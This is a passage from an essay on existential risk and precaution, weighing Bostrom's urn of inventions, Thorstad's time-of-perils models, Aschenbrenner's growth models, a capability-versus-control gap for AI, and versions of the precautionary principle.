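This is useful evidence against the idea that the danger has been rising steadily, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose argument requires only one exceptional invention. Nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima from a chart of explosives drawn in 1935. A measure based on cost also leaves out theft, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, because thieves don't pay to develop the weapons they steal.

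A break in the trend looks most likely in biology. Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start new pandemics single-handedly. Experts disagree about how much such information would help them, and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe both remaining technical obstacles and a steady fall in the skill required. If Esvelt is right, Hanson's missing data series will appear too late to be much use.

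Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. For any unlikely disaster that calls for more government, someone can always propose another unlikely disaster that more government would cause. Bostrom acknowledges that he says little about the second kind. His paper therefore gives one consideration in favour of stronger governance. Even if the hypothesis is true, stronger governance could do more harm than it prevents.

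The hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, as Nielsen accepts. Drawing a black ball would be strong evidence for it, but nobody would want to obtain that evidence, and drawing a thousand white balls proves little about the rest of the urn. Nielsen suggests comparing the hypothesis with a rough opposite, which he calls the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It says that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it, as he did for most of his life.

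Nielsen changed his mind partly because nature has surprised people so often. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen fire because carbon dioxide smothers it. Then their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. Magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen, so a single experiment could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but if they support this scenario, the inhabitants would have every reason to think their world was safe until shortly before they destroyed it. The example shows that a long safe record is compatible with great danger, though it gives no reason to think that the Earth resembles this planet.

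### Invention is not a lottery

Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor itself. He says Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random process and then asks how to survive the result. Ćirković argues that technologies depend on one another in ways people can study, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where some discoveries require others first. Researchers could map this tree, find the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. He compares this to car repair, which may seem hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars but is possible for a mechanic with a good mental map of the parts.

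Bostrom had already conceded part of this. A purely random urn leaves no room for choosing which technologies to develop first, so he amends the metaphor. The balls might have different textures that hint at their colour before anyone draws them. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling one out drags others along. The urn might be long and narrow, because some inventions must come before others, and many scuffling prospectors would be reaching into it at once. Ćirković calls this a mild deviation from the original metaphor, but the change is larger than that, because a map would record both texture and links. The remaining disagreement is about how much anyone can learn about a technology before developing it.

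We probably can't foresee new technologies well enough to rely on our predictions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that many major developments of the past were nowhere near foreseeable, even by people who tried hard to predict them. Experts can be wrong too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was chief of staff of the American armed forces, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Ćirković replies that the burden of proof lies with those who say that no one can map technology, because people have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them. But that record of failed predictions is also a reason to doubt the map.

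A good map would also be dangerous to own, and its makers would have the most reason to keep it secret in the areas where it was most useful. Szilard couldn't explain his worry without spreading the idea, and a public list of black balls would do the same on a larger scale. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way of making a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. Another physicist worked out a design from the few hints Taylor did give.

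Purposeful research may make the world more vulnerable than random discovery would. Nielsen argues that chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the underlying science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He is answering the argument that no easy arrangement can set off a catastrophe, because it would have occurred by chance over billions of years and nobody would be here to discuss it. But he also expects that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are far too many to search. A dangerous technology could therefore stay undiscovered forever unless somebody had a reason to look for it, so Bostrom's claim that continued research will eventually draw any "black ball" from the urn is too strong.

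### Inventions as antidotes

In the simple urn, every ball also has a fixed colour, but the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and flame-resistant materials. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another that is already immune. Bioterrorism would be less frightening in a world with cheap, rapid vaccines and good protective equipment.

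Supporters of fast, open research can argue that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should want to find the antidotes quickly, perhaps by having more researchers draw at once. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, people who draw one ball at a time will find the antidote first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both come out in the same handful, which raises the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the black ball from 50 to only about 55 per cent.

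Faster invention helps more if civilisation can survive for a while between the black ball and its antidote. Suppose the antidote comes five inventions after the black ball, and each year in between carries a 10 per cent chance of devastation. At one invention a year, the chance of avoiding devastation is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 per cent. At five inventions a year, the wait lasts one year and the chance is 90 per cent.

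The calculation works only if an antidote exists. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep the advantage over defence even at technological maturity. The antidotes proposed for nuclear weapons are buildings that withstand the blast and a population spread so thinly that no bomb could kill many people, neither of which is encouraging. The calculation also counts only one black ball. At five inventions a year, the next one also arrives in a fifth of the time. Researchers may keep up if the protection against it is another invention, but if it is a treaty or a system of inspection, governments have only a fifth of the time to set it up.

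## Whether governance lags, and whether the danger will pass

A short deadline is a problem only if governments tend to miss it. The argument for precaution assumes that they do, because wisdom grows more slowly than capability. Many of its supporters also assume that the danger is temporary, and that a civilisation can expect a very long future if it survives the next few centuries. The evidence for each assumption is patchy.

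### Measuring the gap

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap for AI as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things that AI systems can do at time *t*. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. Control in this sense is narrower than wisdom, because people could control AI perfectly and still use it for bad ends. If capability grows faster than control, G rises.

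Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate. Suppose a river is 2 metres deep and the flood wall beside it is 5 metres high. The river then rises to 3 metres while the town raises the wall to 5.5. G, the river's height minus the wall's, has gone from −3 to −2.5, but the town is still dry. In the next town, the river stays at 6 metres beside a 5-metre wall, so the town is flooded even though the gap is steady.

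The subtraction works for rivers because we measure both the water and the wall in metres. AI capability and control have no unit in common, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that putting each on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. Suppose AI models' score on some test rises from 40 to 80 out of 100, a gain of 0.4, while the number of trained inspectors rises from 50 to 100. The same increase in inspectors counts as a gain of 0.25 if their scale runs up to 200, so the gap widens, but as a gain of 0.5 if it runs up to 100, so the gap narrows.

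Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the formula as shorthand. In practice they would keep a separate requirement for each way things could go wrong, and ask whether specific safeguards can detect that harm and stop it in time. The answer depends on the setting as well as the technology. The same model might pass if it can only read a database but fail if it has permission to alter it.

Checking whether each hazard has enough governance is a better test than comparing total capability with total governance, because totals hide weak points. A civilisation that controls nineteen deadly hazards perfectly and the twentieth only half the time has an average score of 97.5 per cent and an even chance of disaster.

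The test has a weakness too, since it covers only hazards that someone has already listed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the example of decision-makers in 1925. They might have passed every test they could think of without having one for the hydrogen bomb. Comparing rates of change is therefore still useful, because if new hazards arrive faster than institutions can assess them, some will go untested.

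### Do institutions keep up?

Capability and governance can both be measured in time. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time people need to assess each change and respond.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rough idea of how quickly AI capabilities can advance. In early 2023 the best language models did little better than guessing on science questions that required careful reasoning. By March 2025 they outscored experts with PhDs. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its original timetable left most of the obligations until August 2026. The law was scheduled to take more than twice as long to go from proposal to general application as the models took to go from near-guessing to expert scores.

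ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had hardly considered. Pessimists can point out that the draft was out of date before it passed, and optimists can answer that the legislators noticed and changed it.

This is good evidence that legislation is slow but weaker evidence that the slowness is dangerous. Test scores don't measure harm. Existing rules may already cover a new system, and a developer can postpone a release until safeguards are ready, though competition may discourage the delay.

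The mismatch would become much worse if AI speeds up research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility of a century of technological progress in under a decade. At ten times the usual pace, fifty years' worth of inventions would appear in the five years it might take to negotiate and apply a law. AI might speed up governance as well. Clarke and Whittlestone mention better translation between negotiators, mechanisms that reward truthful reporting, and languages for writing conditional commitments, for example on nuclear disarmament. These would help with drafting and bargaining, but it is less clear that they would help states trust one another sooner.

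Institutions have caught up with a technology's dangers before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it took effect in 1989, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

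The length of the lag in regulating ozone-depleting chemicals depends on the starting point. Governments agreed on a treaty thirteen years after the first warning, but more than fifty years after the first commercial sales. Their response was still adequate, because the ozone layer is recovering, although scientists don't expect the Antarctic part to return to its 1980 state until the 2060s. Their task was easier because a small number of companies made the chemicals, affordable substitutes were available, and treaty members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

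Smallpox is an even more impressive case of cooperation between rival states, since the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the eradication campaign during the Cold War. The World Health Organization intensified its programme in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But smallpox is a poor counterexample to the idea that governance lags behind technology. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, so the basic tool existed for 171 years before the intensified campaign began. Improvements to the vaccine explain only part of the delay.

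Both successes also followed a long period of harm that people could survive and study. A weapon that destroyed a civilisation in its first year would allow no such period. Failures are also easy to find. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. A fair test would choose hazards without regard to how they turned out, then count how often institutions acted in time.

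### Judging from a history that people survived

Even a fair count of governance failures would leave out the worst kind, because nobody would survive to record it. Humanity's survival since the first nuclear weapons in 1945 could reflect either adequate institutions or luck.

The evidence is weak even without this problem. If the risk of self-destruction had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of surviving 81 years would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 per cent. If it had been 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 92 per cent. Survival therefore favours the lower-risk hypothesis by only about two to one. Some philosophers give survival even less weight, because anyone who looks back at the record must belong to a civilisation that survived, whichever hypothesis is true. Others think survivors may still count their survival as evidence.

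Researchers can partly avoid the problem for natural risks by looking at other species. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. The estimate draws on the history of natural catastrophes and on how long mammal species typically last. This method doesn't work for technological risks, because no other species has built bombs. Researchers can count near misses instead, but they then have to guess how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

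### The time of perils

Carl Sagan called the present age the *time of perils*. On this view, a young technological civilisation gains the means to destroy itself, then either learns to limit what its members may do or perishes. The *time of perils hypothesis* is that existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Toby Ord supports the hypothesis by comparing humanity to an infant. Humanity may mature by acquiring "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. It could become more patient as a whole even if the average person did not, just as a well-designed institution can be more careful than its staff.

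Ord is right that the danger can't stay at his estimate for long. At one chance in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and a 3 per cent chance of lasting twenty. But this means only that the dangerous period would be short, and it could end in disaster just as easily as in maturity.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that it matters a great deal whether the danger will pass. Many writers believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, but Thorstad finds that the first belief usually counts against the second.

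His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives each century of human existence the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of every century gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The whole expected future is therefore worth 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999*v* if it is 0.1 per cent.

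Now suppose that this century's risk can be cut by a fraction *f* while later risks stay the same. The gain is *fv*, whatever the value of *r*, because a higher *r* means a larger reduction in risk but a smaller expected future, and the two effects cancel. If *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.5, for example, this century's risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent, so the chance of surviving it rises by 0.1. Survival is worth 5*v* (*v* for this century and 4*v* for the expected future after it), so the gain is 0.5*v*. If *r* were 0.02, halving this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by only 0.01, but survival would be worth 50*v*, so the gain would again be 0.5*v*.

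*High risk, low reward* then considers several assumptions that might restore the astronomical value. If successive centuries are worth *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by 10 per cent still gains only 0.5*v*. If every century is instead worth *v*, but the 10 per cent cut applies to all of them, the gain is about 0.56*v*. Even a 90 per cent cut in every century gains only 45*v*, which is large but not astronomical.

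The answer is very different if this century is a time of perils, with the risk still at 20 per cent now but only 0.1 per cent in every later century. The future after this century is then worth 999*v*, and halving the present risk raises the chance of reaching it by 0.1. The gain is about 100*v*, 200 times as much as before.

This result requires the danger to be brief and the safety afterwards to be very good. Thorstad's figures for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, starting from 20 per cent, fall quickly when either condition fails:

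| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1 per cent | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01 per cent | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

(His text gives 160 centuries for the case of two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table both give 16.) He compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put great effort into surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the days they have.

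Thorstad doubts that wisdom will end the danger. Those who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so by their own reasoning the risk should rise. He finds Ord's appeal to civilisational virtues short on detail. Unity, for example, would make each state care about everyone instead of only its own citizens. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population would then consider only twenty times as many people, and India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, would consider less than seven times as many. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent per century would be a two-hundredfold reduction, which is much larger than either of these increases.

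That calculation probably underrates unity. It treats cooperation as a way of making governments care more, but states in an arms race may lack only a reliable agreement to stop. Such an agreement could remove that danger entirely, regardless of how many citizens each state has. Thorstad is more convincing about patience. He doubts that voters would accept a government that cares much more about the distant future than they do.

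Thorstad also considers settling other planets. This would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine that controlled all life on Earth.

His paper leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period by placing civilisation under a single body able to manage its risks. Thorstad says in a footnote that this question is too difficult to settle in a paper, but it is a large omission for anyone who expects such AI soon. He has also become slightly less confident in rejecting the hypothesis. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) called it "probably false", while in the later paper he says only that it is not well supported.

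Someone can accept most of Thorstad's criticism and still think the stakes are enormous. Suppose they give a 10 per cent chance that risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays constant. Halving the present risk then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 100*v* plus 0.9 × 0.5*v*, or about 10*v*. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 10 per cent chance of lasting safety. Even 0.5*v* is substantial, since it is the value of half a century of human civilisation. Thorstad allows that some precautions may be worth their cost for the benefit of people alive today. His argument is a strong case against treating existential risk as overwhelmingly more important than everything else, but it is compatible with a good deal of ordinary caution.

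### Would faster growth shorten the danger?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) offers an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. In its model, an economy produces consumer goods, which raise existential risk, and safety goods, which lower it. The annual risk is proportional to *C*<sup>*ε*</sup>/*H*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *C* is total consumption and *H* is total safety spending. If *ε* is larger than *β*, growth in both at the same rate raises the risk. With the illustrative values *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety spending raises it by about 7 per cent. Aschenbrenner thinks the past century fits this pattern.

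People in the model escape the danger because they get richer. A second car matters less to them than the first, while staying alive matters as much as ever, so they move workers and scientists into safety work. The risk rises for a long time and then falls towards zero. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which countries get dirtier as they industrialise and cleaner once they are rich enough to make reducing pollution a priority.

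Faster growth brings the turning point forward. In a simulation by Aschenbrenner, the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 19.3 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Raising population growth from 1 to 2 per cent for thirty years, which speeds up the whole economy in this model, increased the chance to 20.8 per cent. A boom followed by an equal slump lowered it by about 0.17 percentage points, because people ran extra risks without ending up richer.

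He acknowledges that the numbers prove little. He chose several of them for illustration, and the curve takes hundreds or thousands of years to unfold, so someone examining the data centuries after the burst of growth would see only that it had increased the risk. If danger grows too quickly compared with the returns to research, catastrophe is inevitable whatever society does, a case he found "surprisingly possible".

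Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils but has three main doubts. Most people who worry about existential risk blame technology, not consumption. Safety research can create dangers of its own, since a machine that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, although each country would rather let the others pay for global safety.

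Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model to answer the first doubt. In its simplest form, each level of technology carries its own annual risk, and the total danger depends on how long humanity stays at each level. If a dangerous stretch carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, a civilisation that takes a hundred years to cross it has a 61 per cent chance of survival, and one that takes fifty has a 78 per cent chance. Stopping halfway would eventually be fatal, because the annual risk would continue. Repeatedly returning to 1924 would also be fatal, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time until one went wrong.

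They then add a government that trades consumption against safety and becomes stricter as its citizens get richer, so faster growth tends to reduce the total risk further. In their worked example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent.

The same paper contains a counterexample very close to Bostrom's argument. Suppose safety measures improve with time, on a schedule that technology doesn't affect. Let the annual risk be *A* × *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology stays at *A* = 1, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), the chance is 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero.

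Much of the dispute is therefore about where wisdom comes from. Faster technological progress helps if people become careful as they get richer, but it can be fatal if they need decades to argue, negotiate and learn from mistakes. The Montreal Protocol partly supports both views, since rich countries led the way and scientists needed years to understand the damage to the ozone layer.

Wealth also does little to reduce rivalry between states. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter objects that fear of conquest can drive states to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, which is a considerable concession because people who believe in the gap expect exactly that kind of failure.

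The models also treat the danger mainly as a feature of each level of technology. In Bostrom's urn, the danger comes from the act of discovery. If every draw carries a fixed risk, drawing faster doesn't change the total risk for a given number of draws, and the only way to avoid the later risks is to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous here, because it depends on whether two risky experiments are more dangerous at the same time than one after the other, and on whether one safety measure can cover both. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against many laboratories at once, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

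A reader in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another forum discussion, suspects that the case for speed fails if risk peaks very high, as it might with AI. In the simple model, a high peak is, if anything, a reason to get through it quickly. But the reader also suggests spending more on safety to lower the peak before humanity reaches it, and a civilisation that is still fairly safe may need time to do that.

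A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". If growth is already below that rate, slowing it further reduces both consumption and safety, whereas if growth is above it, slowing down improves safety but reduces consumption. This result applies to the pace of technology as a whole, and the 2024 version acknowledges that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more for safety than changing the overall pace.

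## From the gap to a precautionary policy

Models of overall growth don't settle how people should treat a particular invention that might ruin them. The gap doesn't settle it either, because a fact about human shortcomings implies nothing about what to do until someone adds a judgement about what is worth protecting. Written out in full, the argument for precaution is:

1. Some technological capabilities can cause an irreversible catastrophe.
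2. Humanity's present wisdom is too weak to manage those capabilities reliably.
3. Trial and error fails where nobody could learn from the failure.
4. People ought to bear substantial costs to avoid an irreversible catastrophe.
5. Therefore, people ought to take protective action before anyone has proved that a capability will cause harm.

The claims about capabilities, wisdom and trial and error are factual, so evidence could overturn them. The claim about how much to give up for precaution is a value judgement. Someone who cared only about the next ten years could accept all of the factual claims and still refuse to give up much. The word "reliably" also contains a smaller, implicit value judgement, since a failure rate of one in a thousand is good enough for a vending machine but not for a safeguard against extinction.

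Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error does not work for existential risks. People learned to cope with dangerous animals, epidemics and industrial accidents by seeing what happened, limiting the damage and doing better next time, but after an existential catastrophe there is no next time. People can still learn a good deal from smaller failures, so trial and error is hopeless only for steps whose failure nobody could contain. Small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate the effects of large ones, and a laboratory can safely run thousands of experiments if every failure stays inside the building.

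The conclusion also leaves open which protective action to take. In the same paper, Bostrom recommended regulating advanced nanotechnology internationally, with military force as a last resort against states that refused to join. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers. Someone else could accept the same premises but prefer a moratorium or more safety inspectors. To choose between such measures, people need to know how much each would lower the risk, what it would cost and what new dangers it would create.

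They also need to ask who would carry out the measure. Governments that are too unwise to manage a dangerous technology may be too unwise to manage a ban on it. This does not always defeat the case for a ban, because leaving a laboratory shut takes less judgement than running it safely. However, keeping every laboratory in the world shut takes far more coordination.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

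The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the *weak* version of the principle, which rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action.

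In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and agreed on a more demanding version of the precautionary principle. This *strong* version puts the burden of proof on the people who propose an activity, so a developer has to show that a product is safe before using it.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) defended a version of the principle that applies only to catastrophes. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two are examples of poor insight and poor coordination. They help explain why the gap might justify a general rule, since people who judged every case well would not need one.

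Suppose a company wants to sell a new crop spray, and a preliminary study links it to skin rashes. Under the weak principle, regulators can't ignore the study just because it is preliminary, but they may decide that a warning label is enough. Under the strong principle, the company can't sell the spray until it shows that the spray is safe. The catastrophe version doesn't apply, because rashes heal, but it would apply if the study suggested that the spray could permanently wipe out the world's pollinating insects.

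Regulators do not appear to have always followed the weak principle, which Sunstein has dismissed as trivial because he thinks everyone already follows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the weak principle excludes any decision method that would lead to inaction whenever probabilities are missing. Standard cost-benefit analysis is one such method, because it needs numerical probabilities.

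Bostrom accepts the weak principle. He argues that people can act only on their best current estimate of a danger, even if the danger later proves imaginary. The first atomic test was an existential risk given what was known at the time, although physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. He warns that stronger readings, especially about the burden of proof, "can easily become unreasonably simplistic". Druzin, Boute and Ramsden go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), deriving from the principle a legal duty on states to regulate AI.

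### The mathematics of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the best-known mathematical case for the catastrophe version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define *ruin* as a loss from which no recovery is possible. A gambler who loses a tenth of their money can win it back, but one who loses everything has nothing left to bet.

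If each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 trials is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1 per cent. Smaller risks accumulate in the same way, but more slowly. If the chance of ruin is one in ten thousand per trial, the chance of surviving 100 trials is 99 per cent, but the chance of surviving 10,000 is also about 37 per cent. Each trial may look reasonable in isolation, but whatever justifies one also justifies the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

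That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the trials continuing and the risk not falling much. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with every trial, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of trials is about 98 per cent. The calculation is a good reason to stop judging such risks one at a time, but it doesn't show that a civilisation must refuse all of them.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it, however small, would outweigh any finite benefit. This argument fails when refusing a technology could also lead to ruin. A civilisation that rejected rockets for fear of what they could do might be unable to deflect an asteroid. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so expected harm gives no reason to prefer either. The obvious repair is to choose the option with the lower probability of ruin, which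 replaces an absolute prohibition with a judgement based on estimates of risk.

Their principle covers only harm that could spread through a whole system. It doesn't cover a person's death while crossing the road, because that death doesn't cause others. They accepted small-scale nuclear power because an accident would stay local. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and so can't be recalled. The distinction is useful, but their treatment of crops shows how much it leaves to judgement. Harm that can spread isn't always ruinous. Invasive species, for example, have crossed continents without ending agriculture.

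Advocates of precaution argue that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. That is true of one round, but a player who had survived a thousand would have good reason to think the gun was empty. A new technology has a short track record, so having survived it so far is only weak evidence that it is safe.

The argument from scientific doubt is more persuasive. If climate models are unreliable, the outcome could be much worse than predicted as well as much better, and the chance of a better outcome can't compensate for the risk of ruin. Distrust of the models is therefore not a reason to relax, though people who distrust them often treat it as one. The same reasoning applies to ignorance about any transformative technology, provided that ruin is a realistic outcome.

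Even so, Taleb and colleagues would support Bostrom only in part, because they think the safest response to a threat of ruin is usually to stop the activity that causes it. They argue that adding a new intervention to a complicated system is likely to create dangers of its own.

### When precaution is dangerous

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) turned a similar worry into an objection to the strong principle itself, arguing that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A rule against creating risks would therefore forbid regulators both from approving a new drug, because it may harm patients, and from blocking it, because patients may die of the disease.

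The usual reply is that precaution applies only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This works well for many pollutants, but less well for technologies that might either cause or prevent a catastrophe, as Bostrom thought superintelligence could. People then have to work out which danger is greater, and the advice to be careful doesn't help them do that.

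In later work, Sunstein considers what regulators should do when they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. One possible rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second option, which looks sensible when the probabilities are unknown.

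Maximin can also give absurd results. Suppose a new technology would bring somewhere between a gain of $2 billion a year and a loss of $10 million, while banning it would bring nothing. Maximin requires the ban, because zero is better than a loss. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he allowed some exceptions. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, had proposed four conditions for using it:

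- people have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject could have unacceptable results;
- the threats they consider are credible.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, builds on these conditions and favours maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar and caution doesn't cost too much. He objects that maximin is trivial when caution costs almost nothing, since everyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe, and that when caution costs a lot, people do care about the gains they give up. He mentions AI as a case where eliminating the worst outcomes would also sacrifice extraordinary benefits to health and wealth.

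The condition about gains is therefore the weak point in using maximin to support the argument from the gap. Bostrom, who wanted his life-extension pill straight away, clearly cares a good deal about what technology could bring. A temporary restriction fits the condition better than a permanent one because it only delays most of the gains. But people who die during the delay miss those gains completely, so its length matters.

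Sunstein nevertheless supports strong protective measures when genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

### The proactionary principle

In 2004 the philosopher Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, proposed the *proactionary principle*, which treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable to humanity. It would reverse the burden of proof by requiring anyone who wants to restrict a technology to justify the restriction, counting the benefits lost as well as the harms avoided. More also wanted society to deal with known threats before hypothetical ones, and to judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones.

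This helps correct a common bias. People notice the victims of a bad drug, but rarely those who died because a good drug came late. More's approach also suits most inventions, since people can try them, find the faults and fix them. Taleb and colleagues agree that progress has come from this kind of tinkering, but they add that a mistake must not be able to bring down the whole system.

More's preference for known threats is much harder to defend for a technology that could cause an unprecedented catastrophe, because the threat stays hypothetical until the catastrophe happens. Opponents of the first nuclear reactor or the first engineered virus could not have pointed to past disasters, and a society that waited for a disaster before acting would be relying on the first one to be small.

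Nobody can prove in advance that a new technology is safe or that it is dangerous, so a rule about the burden of proof often decides the matter before anyone has looked at the evidence. It is better to ask which mistake people could correct. People may die because a safe technology was wrongly delayed, but it can still be released later, whereas nobody can undo the release of one that ends civilisation. Option value is therefore a reason for caution, but only while the delay is temporary, since a permanent ban could lead to permanent stagnation.

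### Can a small chance of catastrophe justify anything?

Precaution against improbable catastrophes is open to Pascal's mugging, and the problem gets worse as the number of possible catastrophes grows. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and unknown probabilities. If it spent 0.1 per cent of its income on eliminating each of 1,000 hazards, it would have nothing left for anything else, including very bad dangers with a 90 per cent chance of occurring.

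Gardiner's answer is to consider only credible threats. Sunstein points out that this reintroduces probabilities, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging it very unlikely. That drawback seems acceptable, since people can often tell a serious hypothesis from an idle one without an exact number. They can ask whether it fits established science, whether anyone can describe how the harm would occur, and whether something similar has happened before. An engineered pandemic meets these criteria better than a machine that accidentally destroys the universe.

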